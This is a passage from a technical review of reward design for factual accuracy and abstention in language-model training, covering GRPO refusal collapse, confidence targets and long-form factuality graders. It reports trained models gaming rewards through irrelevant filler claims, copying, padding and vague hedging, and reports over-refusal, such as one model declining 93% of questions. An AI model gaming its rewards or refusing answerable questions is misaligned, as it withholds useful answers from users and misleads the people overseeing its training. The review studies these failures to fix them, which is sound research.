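Suppose the model declines in seven of eight samples and answers in one, and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 4.5. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros. Their mean is −0.56 and their standard deviation is 1.49, so the answer gets an advantage of −2.65. If the answer is right, the rewards are 1 and seven zeros, and its advantage is +2.65. The advantages would be the same with a penalty of 1 or 100.

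In such groups, a right answer counts as much as a wrong one, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With λ = 4.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right learns to answer more often, although it would lose an average of 0.65 points per answer under the designer's rule. The same happens on every question where the model's chance of being right is between 50% and 82%.

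The distortion appears when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When the model answers often, GRPO pushes in the right direction on these questions. Che and colleagues calculate that, if each question had its own *v*, the model would settle at an answer rate of roughly one divided by the group size. The number of samples per question, rather than the penalty, would then determine how often the model answers. They tested the calculation by training only a four-parameter decision rule on a signal from a frozen language model. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not affect the direction or strength of training.

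If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals and so provide no training signal. Some trainers discard such groups and sample new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward's average effect on the model per sampled response unchanged, so the collapse into refusal continues.

### TruthRL and a fixed penalty of 1

*TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group contains three refusals and five wrong answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-valued reward, each refusal gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong answer about −0.77, so the model learns to decline.

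*TruthRL* reports that this training made refusals more common on one group of questions and less common on another. Che and colleagues see no conflict with their theory. The penalty is already 1, so GRPO's scaling can't move the threshold. Answering every question may also have earned points on average if the training questions were easy enough or came with retrieved documents. They add that a rising average reward doesn't prove that training works, because the reward also rises during a collapse.

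A fixed penalty of 1 still gives every user a threshold of 50%. A user who needs answers that are at least 90% likely to be right needs a different penalty, and so a differently trained model, unless one model can learn to follow stated targets.

### Can a model follow a stated confidence target?

Wu and colleagues tried to teach a model with 4 billion parameters to follow a target stated in the prompt. For each mathematics problem, they drew a target *t* at random and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). The model's refusal rate hardly depended on the target, and the model declined too often even when the target was 0% and wrong answers carried no penalty. They attributed this to the noise from training on many targets at once.

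He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause. If half of a group declines and the other half answers wrongly, GRPO gives the refusals an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1, whether the target is 50% with a penalty of 1 or 90% with a penalty of 9. The target and penalty cancel out in the same way in any group with only two different rewards. Groups that included correct answers, wrong answers and refusals were rare and became rarer during training, so the model got almost no direct signal about what the target meant.

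The RLEC method subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The large penalties for high targets then dominate training, so RLEC gradually scales them down. By the end of training, it multiplies all rewards for a target *t* by 1 − *t*. For a target of 90%, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, instead of 1 and −9. Both rewards shrink by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 90%.

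Each part of the method seems necessary. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the refusal rates for different targets became almost identical again. Using the small penalties from the start had the same effect, and keeping the large ones throughout made the refusal rate fluctuate sharply.

With RLEC, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's average refusal rate on eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was declining selectively, but on average it missed the 90% target by about nine points.

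The shortfall was much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model was right only 4.75% of the time when it had to answer. When it could decline, its average shortfall from the targets was equivalent to getting about 8% of its answers right at every target. Its score was negative, so it would have done better by declining every question. RLEC seems to work mainly where the model has some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

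RLEC didn't collapse, even though declining is still a discrete action. One likely reason is that answering every question didn't lose points on average, at least once the penalties had shrunk. On the test questions, the model was right 57% of the time when forced to answer and the targets averaged 45%, so answering every question would have earned about 0.12 points per question. RLEC might still collapse on questions as hard as those Che and colleagues used.

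### Declining only after training

A developer can avoid the problem by making the model always answer and report a confidence, then replacing low-confidence answers with "I don't know" in use. Wu and colleagues show that this follows from averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds. First they rescale it so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 2*t* − 1, which leaves the threshold at *t*. If the model reports confidence *p*, it answers for every threshold up to *p* and declines for every higher one. With all thresholds equally likely, its average reward is

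2*pc* − *p*²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is exactly the RLCR reward, *c* − (*p* − *c*)², so honest reports earn the most on average. Every attempt provides a signal about the whole range of thresholds, instead of one threshold drawn at random.

Wu and colleagues measured how much declining improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, declining improved the ratio by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale for their 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This measure compares each model with its own performance when it answers everything, and doesn't directly count the right answers lost by declining. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was about as low as those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it knew far fewer answers. This is weaker evidence, because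 a model that always reported the same low confidence would also have a low calibration error there.

Che and colleagues trained their models in a similar way on the mixture that had caused the collapse. They gave a bonus of 2 for a right answer because RLCR's bonus of 1 rewards accuracy too weakly on very hard questions. In the three runs with the smaller model, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run with the larger model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs don't show whether confidence the model writes as text would work as well.

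A proper scoring rule can still train a model poorly if it gives the same score to a range of confidence reports. In another simulation, Che and colleagues gave all reports below a 75% threshold the same score, which left the rule proper but not strictly proper. The learned confidence settled at 74.99%, and the model's decisions got worse. Applying the threshold only after training avoids this problem.

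He and colleagues compared RLEC with an RLCR model whose answers they discarded whenever its confidence was below the target. They scored a right answer as 1 − *t*, a wrong one as −*t* and declining as 0. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214 per question), while RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 against 0.236).

They also compared the larger models' error rates at equal coverage, which shows how well each method selects which questions to answer, regardless of how often it declines. RLEC was slightly better when they pooled all the questions, and RLCR was slightly better when they weighted each benchmark equally. RLEC had a clearer advantage in controlling how often the model declined. The RLCR model reported confidence only in multiples of 10%, so moving the threshold from 81% to 89% changed nothing. RLEC's refusal rate on competition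 mathematics rose fairly smoothly as they raised the target one percentage point at a time.

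## What happens when the model chooses which claims to make?

In a long answer, a model can leave out individual claims without refusing the whole question. When asked for a biography, it can skip the dates it isn't sure of or fill the space with safe facts about the person's profession. A refusal rate doesn't count either choice because the model still answers.

### How graders score a long answer

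A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so grading it as simply right or wrong loses most of the detail. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A grader checks each fact against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and factual precision is the share of facts that the source supports. Every fact counts equally, and the score excludes answers in which the model declines to respond.

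Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise this score by writing fewer facts. In the biographies they tested, facts near the end were more often wrong than those near the beginning, so a model could improve its precision by stopping early. The score also doesn't reward detail. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so researchers turned to automatic graders. Human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, which counted against the score, but the automatic version of FActScore checks only whether the source supports each fact. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later grader that uses web search results, doesn't check relevance either.

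It does take account of how much an answer contains. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them are supported, its precision is *S*/*T*. Its recall is *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. *VERISCORE* sets *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. The score, called F1 at *K*, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, it simplifies to

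F1 at *K* = 2*S*/(*T* + *K*).

Suppose a model is writing about a little-known physicist. It could state five obvious facts about the physicist, each 98% likely to be right, ten ordinary ones at 80%, and twenty finer details at 50%. It could also state twenty general facts about physics, each also 98% likely to be right. The table uses the expected number of supported claims and sets *K* to 20.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 at 20 |
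|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious facts only | 5 | 4.9 | 98% | 0.39 |
| Obvious and ordinary facts | 15 | 12.9 | 86% | 0.74 |
| The same, with 14 details | 29 | 19.9 | 69% | 0.81 |
| Everything about the physicist | 35 | 22.9 | 65% | 0.79 |
| General facts about physics | 20 | 19.6 | 98% | 0.98 |

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be right than the answer's current average. If an answer about the physicist already has five facts that are each 98% likely to be right, adding a less certain fact lowers the score, so rewarding precision alone favours the shortest answer.

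F1 at *K* is more lenient. Below *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. After 15 claims the score is 0.74, so a detail with a 50% chance of being right is worth including. Once the answer has *K* supported claims (20 here), recall can't rise any further and only claims that raise precision are worth adding, so *K* acts as a target length.

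The answer in the last row scores best on F1 at *K* and ties for the best precision, but it contains no information about the physicist. It has much the same problem as the Wikipedia article recited in reply to every question.

### Rewarding precision made answers less relevant

Chen and colleagues tested these incentives in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, with the reward

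*S*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *S*) + μ*W*.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Results for different values of the weights λ and μ are averaged over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often a different judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

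| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
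| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 percentage points. The answers also became more detailed, with 30.0 supported claims instead of 23.5. These are clear gains by the usual measures of factuality, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to claims that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

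The 1 in the denominator helps explain why the answers didn't shrink. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that it makes the first term higher for answers with more claims at the same precision. One correct claim with no errors earns 0.50, nine earn 0.90 and 49 earn 0.98. In the physicist example, the five obvious facts earn 0.82 and the twenty general facts earn 0.93. The easiest way to score well under this reward is to write many safe claims.

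Adding the detail reward lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%, while precision and the number of supported claims both rose. But the detail term is very small with λ at 0.01. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, one more supported claim adds about 0.0064 to the reward through the precision term and 0.0003 through the detail term. Some of the difference between these two runs may therefore be due to chance.

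The relevance reward raised the win rate to 54.4%, but precision was 1.6 points lower and answers had one fewer supported claim than with the precision reward alone. Increasing λ to 0.1 produced 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. So in these experiments the model exploited the reward by making irrelevant claims, and rewarding more detail made this worse. This evidence comes from language-model judges, since the study had no human evaluation.

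### When answers did get shorter

Chen and colleagues write that rewarding factuality alone led to much shorter answers, but their published comparison doesn't show this. Other studies report shorter answers, mainly when the reward requires every claim to be correct.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if a judge finds every claim in an answer supported, and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, adding a claim that might be wrong lowers the expected score. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being entirely correct, one with ten claims has a 60% chance, and one with twenty has a 36% chance.

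They subtracted up to 0.2 points for answers with little information. In the example, this could make it worthwhile to go from five claims to ten, which lowers the score by 0.175 points, but not to twenty, which lowers it by 0.415. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B's answers to LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions, shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7. Precision rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the answers lost correct information as well as errors. The number of supported claims per answer fell from about 20 to 14, and from about 7 to 4 when the model answered from a supplied document.

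Wang, Yang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. One gave a point if a judge rated the new answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the longer original answers for their errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, whether or not the claims were true. It produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests.

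Shorter answers don't always contain less correct information. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, but gave it whenever a checker found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents. The number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had removed about three quarters of its errors.

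Two differences may explain why this model kept its correct claims. The second reward doesn't penalize a claim that the documents don't mention, but the first counts it as unsupported, which discourages obscure details even when they are true. The second study also kept a KL penalty, while the first removed it. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a KL weight of 0.001 in a separate comparison, the model exploited the reward with brief, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the result isn't due to the reward alone.

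They compared their method with a reward based on *VERISCORE*. Under the *VERISCORE* reward, the model learned to add irrelevant facts and make vague statements that were trivially true. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9. This supports the finding that rewarding the share of correct claims can make answers less useful without making them short.

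### A fair comparison of five methods

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each method's own set-up as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of the five.

The researchers reproduced some of the published gains. FLAME, which trains on pairs of more and less factual answers, improved the precision of biographies by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper, but a judge preferred its answers to those of a standard training method only 38% of the time, down from 51%. The released FactAlign model again beat its starting model, but a version the researchers trained themselves, without part of the original data, did worse than its own starting model. The released KnowRL model's accuracy on short questions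 rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as reported, but only because the measure excludes refusals. The model declined 93% of the 500 questions and answered two correctly, down from nine.

The researchers then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same questions. No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FactGRPO had one small but significant gain, of 0.017 in F1 at *K* on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. The gain was no longer significant when they raised *K* from 20 to 23. Changing *K* can move the score of the same answers by more than 0.1, far more than any of these methods raised it.

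FAITH, the fifth method, shows that precision doesn't measure how much a model says. Its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. They had the highest precision of any model, at 37%, but an F1 at *K* of only 0.04. The reward probably wasn't the main reason they were so short, because the model already wrote three-word biographies after the first stage of training, which used short answers to quiz questions.

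Amatya and colleagues also counted *filler claims*, which are true but irrelevant to the question. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. One model, when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward.

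Under the same formula, if the model admits it doesn't know, its answer contains no claims and earns zero for precision. The relevance reward adds at most 0.1, so the filler's 0.93 is still much higher. An answer that stays on the subject and earns the full relevance reward needs a precision term above 0.83 to beat the filler. The model can often manage this for a famous person but rarely for an obscure one, so the relevance reward is least effective on the questions where the model gains most by changing the subject.

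This doesn't show that training caused the filler. Every method that gave long answers included filler in more than a third of its biographies. The FactGRPO run used only about a tenth of the published training and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and its reward hardly rose. The run shows that the reward favours filler, but it was too short to contradict the gains that Chen and colleagues reported.

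Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. These figures are upper bounds because two people who checked a sample agreed with nearly all of the filter's decisions to keep a claim as relevant, but with only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

### Copying from the documents

Copying sentences is another safe option for a model that answers from supplied documents, because the documents almost certainly support a copied sentence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied rewards for faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support. Before training, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

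If the documents support a share *s*꜀ of the copied sentences and a share *s*ₐ of the others, and the model copies a fraction ρ of its sentences, the reward is

*s*ₐ + ρ(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ).

Suppose the shares are 96% for copied sentences and 88% for sentences the model writes itself. A model that copies 40% of its sentences earns 0.912, and one that copies everything earns 0.96. The reward goes up even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

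Pham and colleagues trained the model on this reward with GRPO, then tried two common defences, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. The table counts a sentence as "empty" if a checker accepts it from the question alone. For example, if the question is about a song, a sentence saying that the song was released is empty. The last column shows how often the answers contained the expected short answers.

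| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The faithfulness reward came close to its maximum of 100 while the answers shrank to 14 words and lost much of their content. The KL and copy penalties each blocked one easy way to earn the reward but left others open. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty limited copying as intended, but the model then declined nearly two thirds of the questions.

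GRPO makes this worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 75.5% of the supported sentences that the models had written themselves.

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if less than half of it is copied, the documents support it, and the question alone is not enough to support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the answers about as good as the original models'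 answers, and neither judge preferred any of the rival methods to the original models.

A close paraphrase passes the method's copy test, and the trained models refused less often even when the documents didn't contain the answer. Copying is also not always a fault, and the ordinary faithfulness reward may be better for someone who wants exact quotations.

### Rewarding coverage produced padding

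The opposite one-sided reward credits an answer for the expected content it includes and ignores the rest of the text. Trainers often score open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer to that question should contain. The reward is the weighted share of the list that the answer covers, which is a form of recall. About 90% of the items in RubricHub, a widely used collection, require something to be present, and only about 9% require something to be absent.

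In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical part of this collection. Precision here is the share of sentences that are factually correct and necessary for the rubric. The win rate compares each trained model with the original, and the judge didn't see the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
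| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Under the coverage reward, answers became almost four times as long, and precision fell by nearly half. The judge almost always preferred the original model's answers. Adding two items to each rubric that asked for correct answers without padding hardly helped, because they couldn't offset much when every extra sentence might satisfy one of the other items.

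Ryu and colleagues' reward, FORK, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. To decide which sentences are necessary, it splits one unit of credit per rubric item equally among the sentences that address that item. If four sentences tell the patient to see a doctor, each gets a quarter of a unit. A sentence counts as necessary only if its total credit reaches a threshold that a language model sets for the answer. Repetition therefore lowers precision even when every sentence is true.

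This kept most of the gain in recall and raised the win rate to 68.0%. Replacing the harmonic mean with a simple average lowered recall to 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content with higher precision. Training with a reward based only on a judge's overall preference produced nearly the same win rate as FORK, but the answers covered less of the rubric.

The problem was smaller in science, where the coverage reward increased length by about two thirds and still won 38.6% of comparisons. A version of FORK that gave more weight to recall won 61.5%. On a separate set of research questions, this version covered 58.9% of the rubric, compared with 64.4% for the coverage reward, so its shorter answers left out some requested content.

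Each one-sided reward encourages a different kind of bad answer. Rewarding the share of correct claims encourages safe claims that may have little to do with the question, and requiring every claim to be correct encourages short answers. Rewarding support from a document encourages copying, and rewarding coverage encourages padding. Penalising an unwanted habit can replace it with another, as the copy penalty did. FORK and Authored-Sentence Credit worked better because they count a true sentence as a success only if it contributes to the answer. FORK needs a rubric for every question to judge this. Authored-Sentence Credit uses a cruder test that takes less work, but a true and irrelevant sentence can still pass if it isn't taken from the question and the documents support it.

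## How can a reward pay for informative claims?

A reward that depends only on truth favours claims that can't be false, such as "Some country will win the World Cup", an example from *Guessing as Compression*. Penalising false claims has the same weakness. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a model to describe another model's internal activity in words. Penalising false claims throughout training reduced their number, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer and more hedged.

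A fixed penalty per claim doesn't solve this either. The reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a constant ε for each claim, so a true claim earns 1 − ε and a false one −ε. This discourages the model from adding claims that are less than ε likely to be true. But a platitude that is 99% likely to be true still earns more on average than an informative claim that is 70% likely, whatever ε is. To favor informative claims, a reward needs some measure of how informative each claim is.

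The philosopher Karl Popper measured a statement's content by what it rules out. "It will rain on Friday and stay dry on Saturday" rules out more than "It will rain on Friday", so it has more content, but it is also less likely to be true. The simplest measure of content on this view is one minus the statement's probability. Suppose a true claim receives a reward equal to its content and a false claim receives nothing. If content is calculated from the model's own probability *p*, the expected reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%, so the model would do best by making claims it considers equally likely to be true or false, such as predictions of coin flips.

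### How people trade accuracy for precision

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates of unknown quantities. In one question, respondents saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. Although only the wide estimate contained the answer, 90% preferred the narrow one. In an earlier report, *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), respondents imagined that they were senators who had asked two aides for a figure, and chose which aide they would rather consult again.

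Yaniv and Foster explain these preferences with the sum of two penalties. The first is the error relative to the claimed precision, |*t* − *m*|/*g*, where *t* is the true answer, *m* the middle of the interval and *g* its width. This is 14/10 = 1.4 for "140–150" and 16/250 = 0.064 for "50–300". The second grows with the width. If it is α times the natural logarithm of the width, the narrow estimate has the lower total whenever α is above about 0.42. The example is a fairly easy test because the middles of the two intervals were about equally far from the truth, and respondents might have been less forgiving of "80–90".

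With α = 1, the two penalties add up, apart from a constant, to the log score of a Laplace distribution, whose probability falls off exponentially on both sides of *m* at a rate set by *g*. So a proper score for a whole distribution already penalizes both vagueness and error. Under this rule, the best width equals the average error the forecaster expects. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, an interval of this width contains the truth only about 39% of the time.

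People's own intervals are not far from this. For *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The groups' intervals contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time. The group at 43% was supposed to give intervals they were 95% sure of, and a typical member would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. Psychologists usually call this overconfidence, but Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width to signal how large an error to expect, since much wider intervals would be of little use to a listener.

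The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence about what listeners prefer. Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016), in *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, report that attempts to change the listener's purpose didn't affect how overprecise people were. In their own study of 49 people, those who most disliked uncertainty gave narrower intervals. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave answers too precise for their own confidence, even when they could choose any level of precision. If the experiment allowed it, they could say "don't know" instead. A reward that copied people's preferences could therefore teach a model to be too precise as well.

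### How much should a guess rule out?

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives a formula for the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness when a question has a list of possible answers. The formula multiplies the probability that a guess is true by *J* to the power of *Q*, where *Q* is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out. *J* is at least 1, and is larger the more the guesser values information.

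Suppose three candidates, Ahmed, Berg and Cruz, have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning an election.

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value, *J* = 1 | Value, *J* = 3 | Value, *J* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of them | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ahmed or Berg | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| Ahmed | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Berg | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.20 |

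"Ahmed or Berg" has a higher value than "any of them" when 0.8 × *J*^(1/3) is above 1, which means *J* is above 1.25³, or about 1.95. "Ahmed" is the best guess once *J* is above 1.6³, or about 4.10. "Berg" is never the best guess, because it rules out as many candidates as "Ahmed" and is less likely to be true. Adding "and it's cold in London today" to a guess lowers its value, because the guess becomes less probable without ruling out any more candidates.

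In 1967, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a similar trade-off between error and information. His formula takes the guess's probability and subtracts a boldness parameter, between 0 and 1, multiplied by the share of answers the guess leaves open. In the election, it gives the same sequence of best guesses, with switches at a boldness of 0.6 and 0.9. But Dorst and Mandelkern point out that it can rank a contradiction above a possible answer. At a boldness of 0.8, "Cruz" scores 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07, while "Cruz will win and Cruz will lose" leaves no answers open and scores zero. In GRPO, a self-contradictory answer would therefore get a higher advantage than an unlikely but possible one.

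Dorst and Mandelkern support their account mainly with judgements about which guesses sound natural. If a student has a 38% chance of choosing Yale and three other law schools share the rest, "Yale" is a natural guess and "not Yale" is a strange one, even though "not Yale" is 62% likely to be true. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that their formula violates plausible constraints on good guesses and proposes another. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, instead treat a guess as a compressed summary of the speaker's probabilities.

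*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) shows that a language model can learn to make less specific claims when it is less confident, which makes its answers more factual but less detailed. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a system that words each claim as precisely as the evidence supports. The paper also warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much specificity the answers keep and how many of their claims are supported.

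A trainer who used Dorst and Mandelkern's formula as a reward would have to choose *J* and list the possible answers. That is easy for a question about an election but not for a request to write about a little-known physicist.

### Paying for the gain over a reference

A reference forecast can replace the list of answers. The model makes a claim and states a probability *p* that it is true, and the reference, which lacks the model's knowledge, gives the same claim a probability *b*. Once a checker has settled the claim, the model gets

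reward = log *p*(*y*) − log *b*(*y*),

where *y* is the result, and *p*(*y*) and *b*(*y*) are the probabilities that the model and the reference gave to it. A true claim earns ln(*p*/*b*) and a false one earns ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)). If the model is honest, its average reward is

*p* ln(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)).

This is the KL divergence between the model's forecast and the reference. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It measures the information gained over the reference in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

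| Claim | Model | Reference | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average reward | Average if only truth counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 99% | 98% | +0.01 | −0.69 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Informative | 70% | 30% | +0.85 | −0.85 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Common knowledge | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Popular mistake | 5% | 50% | −2.30 | +0.64 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The log-ratio reward is over 100 times larger for the informative claim than for the trivial one, whereas a reward for truth alone favours the trivial claim. The log-ratio reward is larger still for giving a popular mistake a low probability, because a reader who had given the mistake a 50% chance learns a lot from that. The answer "3000, confidence 0%" gets almost no reward, as long as the reference also gives the year 3000 almost no chance.

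Exaggeration still lowers the model's average reward. If it believes 70% but says 90%, the average for the informative claim falls from 0.34 to 0.19. In general, the reward equals the information gain minus a penalty for misstating the probability, much as Brier skill depends on resolution minus reliability. Researchers who combine expert judgements often measure the two separately. TU Delft's *Which score do you think is more important?* explains that experts get one score for statistical accuracy and another for information, and that experts who do well on both can be hard to find.

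Unlike Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, this reward doesn't require the designer to choose a *J*. In the three-candidate election, if the reference gives each candidate a one-in-three chance, "Ahmed, 50%" gains 0.059 nats, "Ahmed or Berg, 80%" gains 0.044 and "any of them, 100%" gains nothing. If the reference already gives the candidates 50%, 30% and 20%, every honest claim earns zero.

Dorst and Mandelkern reject measures based on how much a guess would change the listener's probabilities. When everyone knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, guessing "heads" changes nobody's probabilities, yet it is clearly a better guess than "tails". This is a good objection to using such a measure in a theory of guessing. But in training, a reward of zero seems right for that guess, because the listener has learned nothing.

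In a long answer, the designer should add up the gains instead of averaging them, since an average would again reward stopping after the best claim. Padding then adds little reward, because it takes about 109 of the trivial claims to match one informative one. To avoid rewarding repetition, the reference must account for the claims already checked. Given "She was born in Vienna", it should assign "She was born in Austria" a probability of nearly 100%. If the gains are measured in logarithms, the gains from successive claims then add up to the gain from the whole answer.

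### Filtering out empty claims

Another approach keeps factual precision as the score but removes empty claims first. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden can get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Their method, CORE, removes such claims between the step that splits an answer into claims and the step that checks them.

CORE starts from a short list of "bleached" claims that fit almost any subject, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A language-inference model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is, given this list. The claim's weight is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a claim that is 95% likely gets 0.05 and one that is 1% likely gets 4.6. This weight equals the log-ratio reward for a true claim stated with certainty when the bleached list supplies the reference probability.

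CORE then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another. For example, if an answer includes the claim that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, CORE drops "Michael Collins was a pilot". It also removes claims that follow from the bleached list. The grader then checks the remaining claims and calculates precision as usual.

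To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies full of empty or repetitive sentences.

| Biographies | FActScore precision | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
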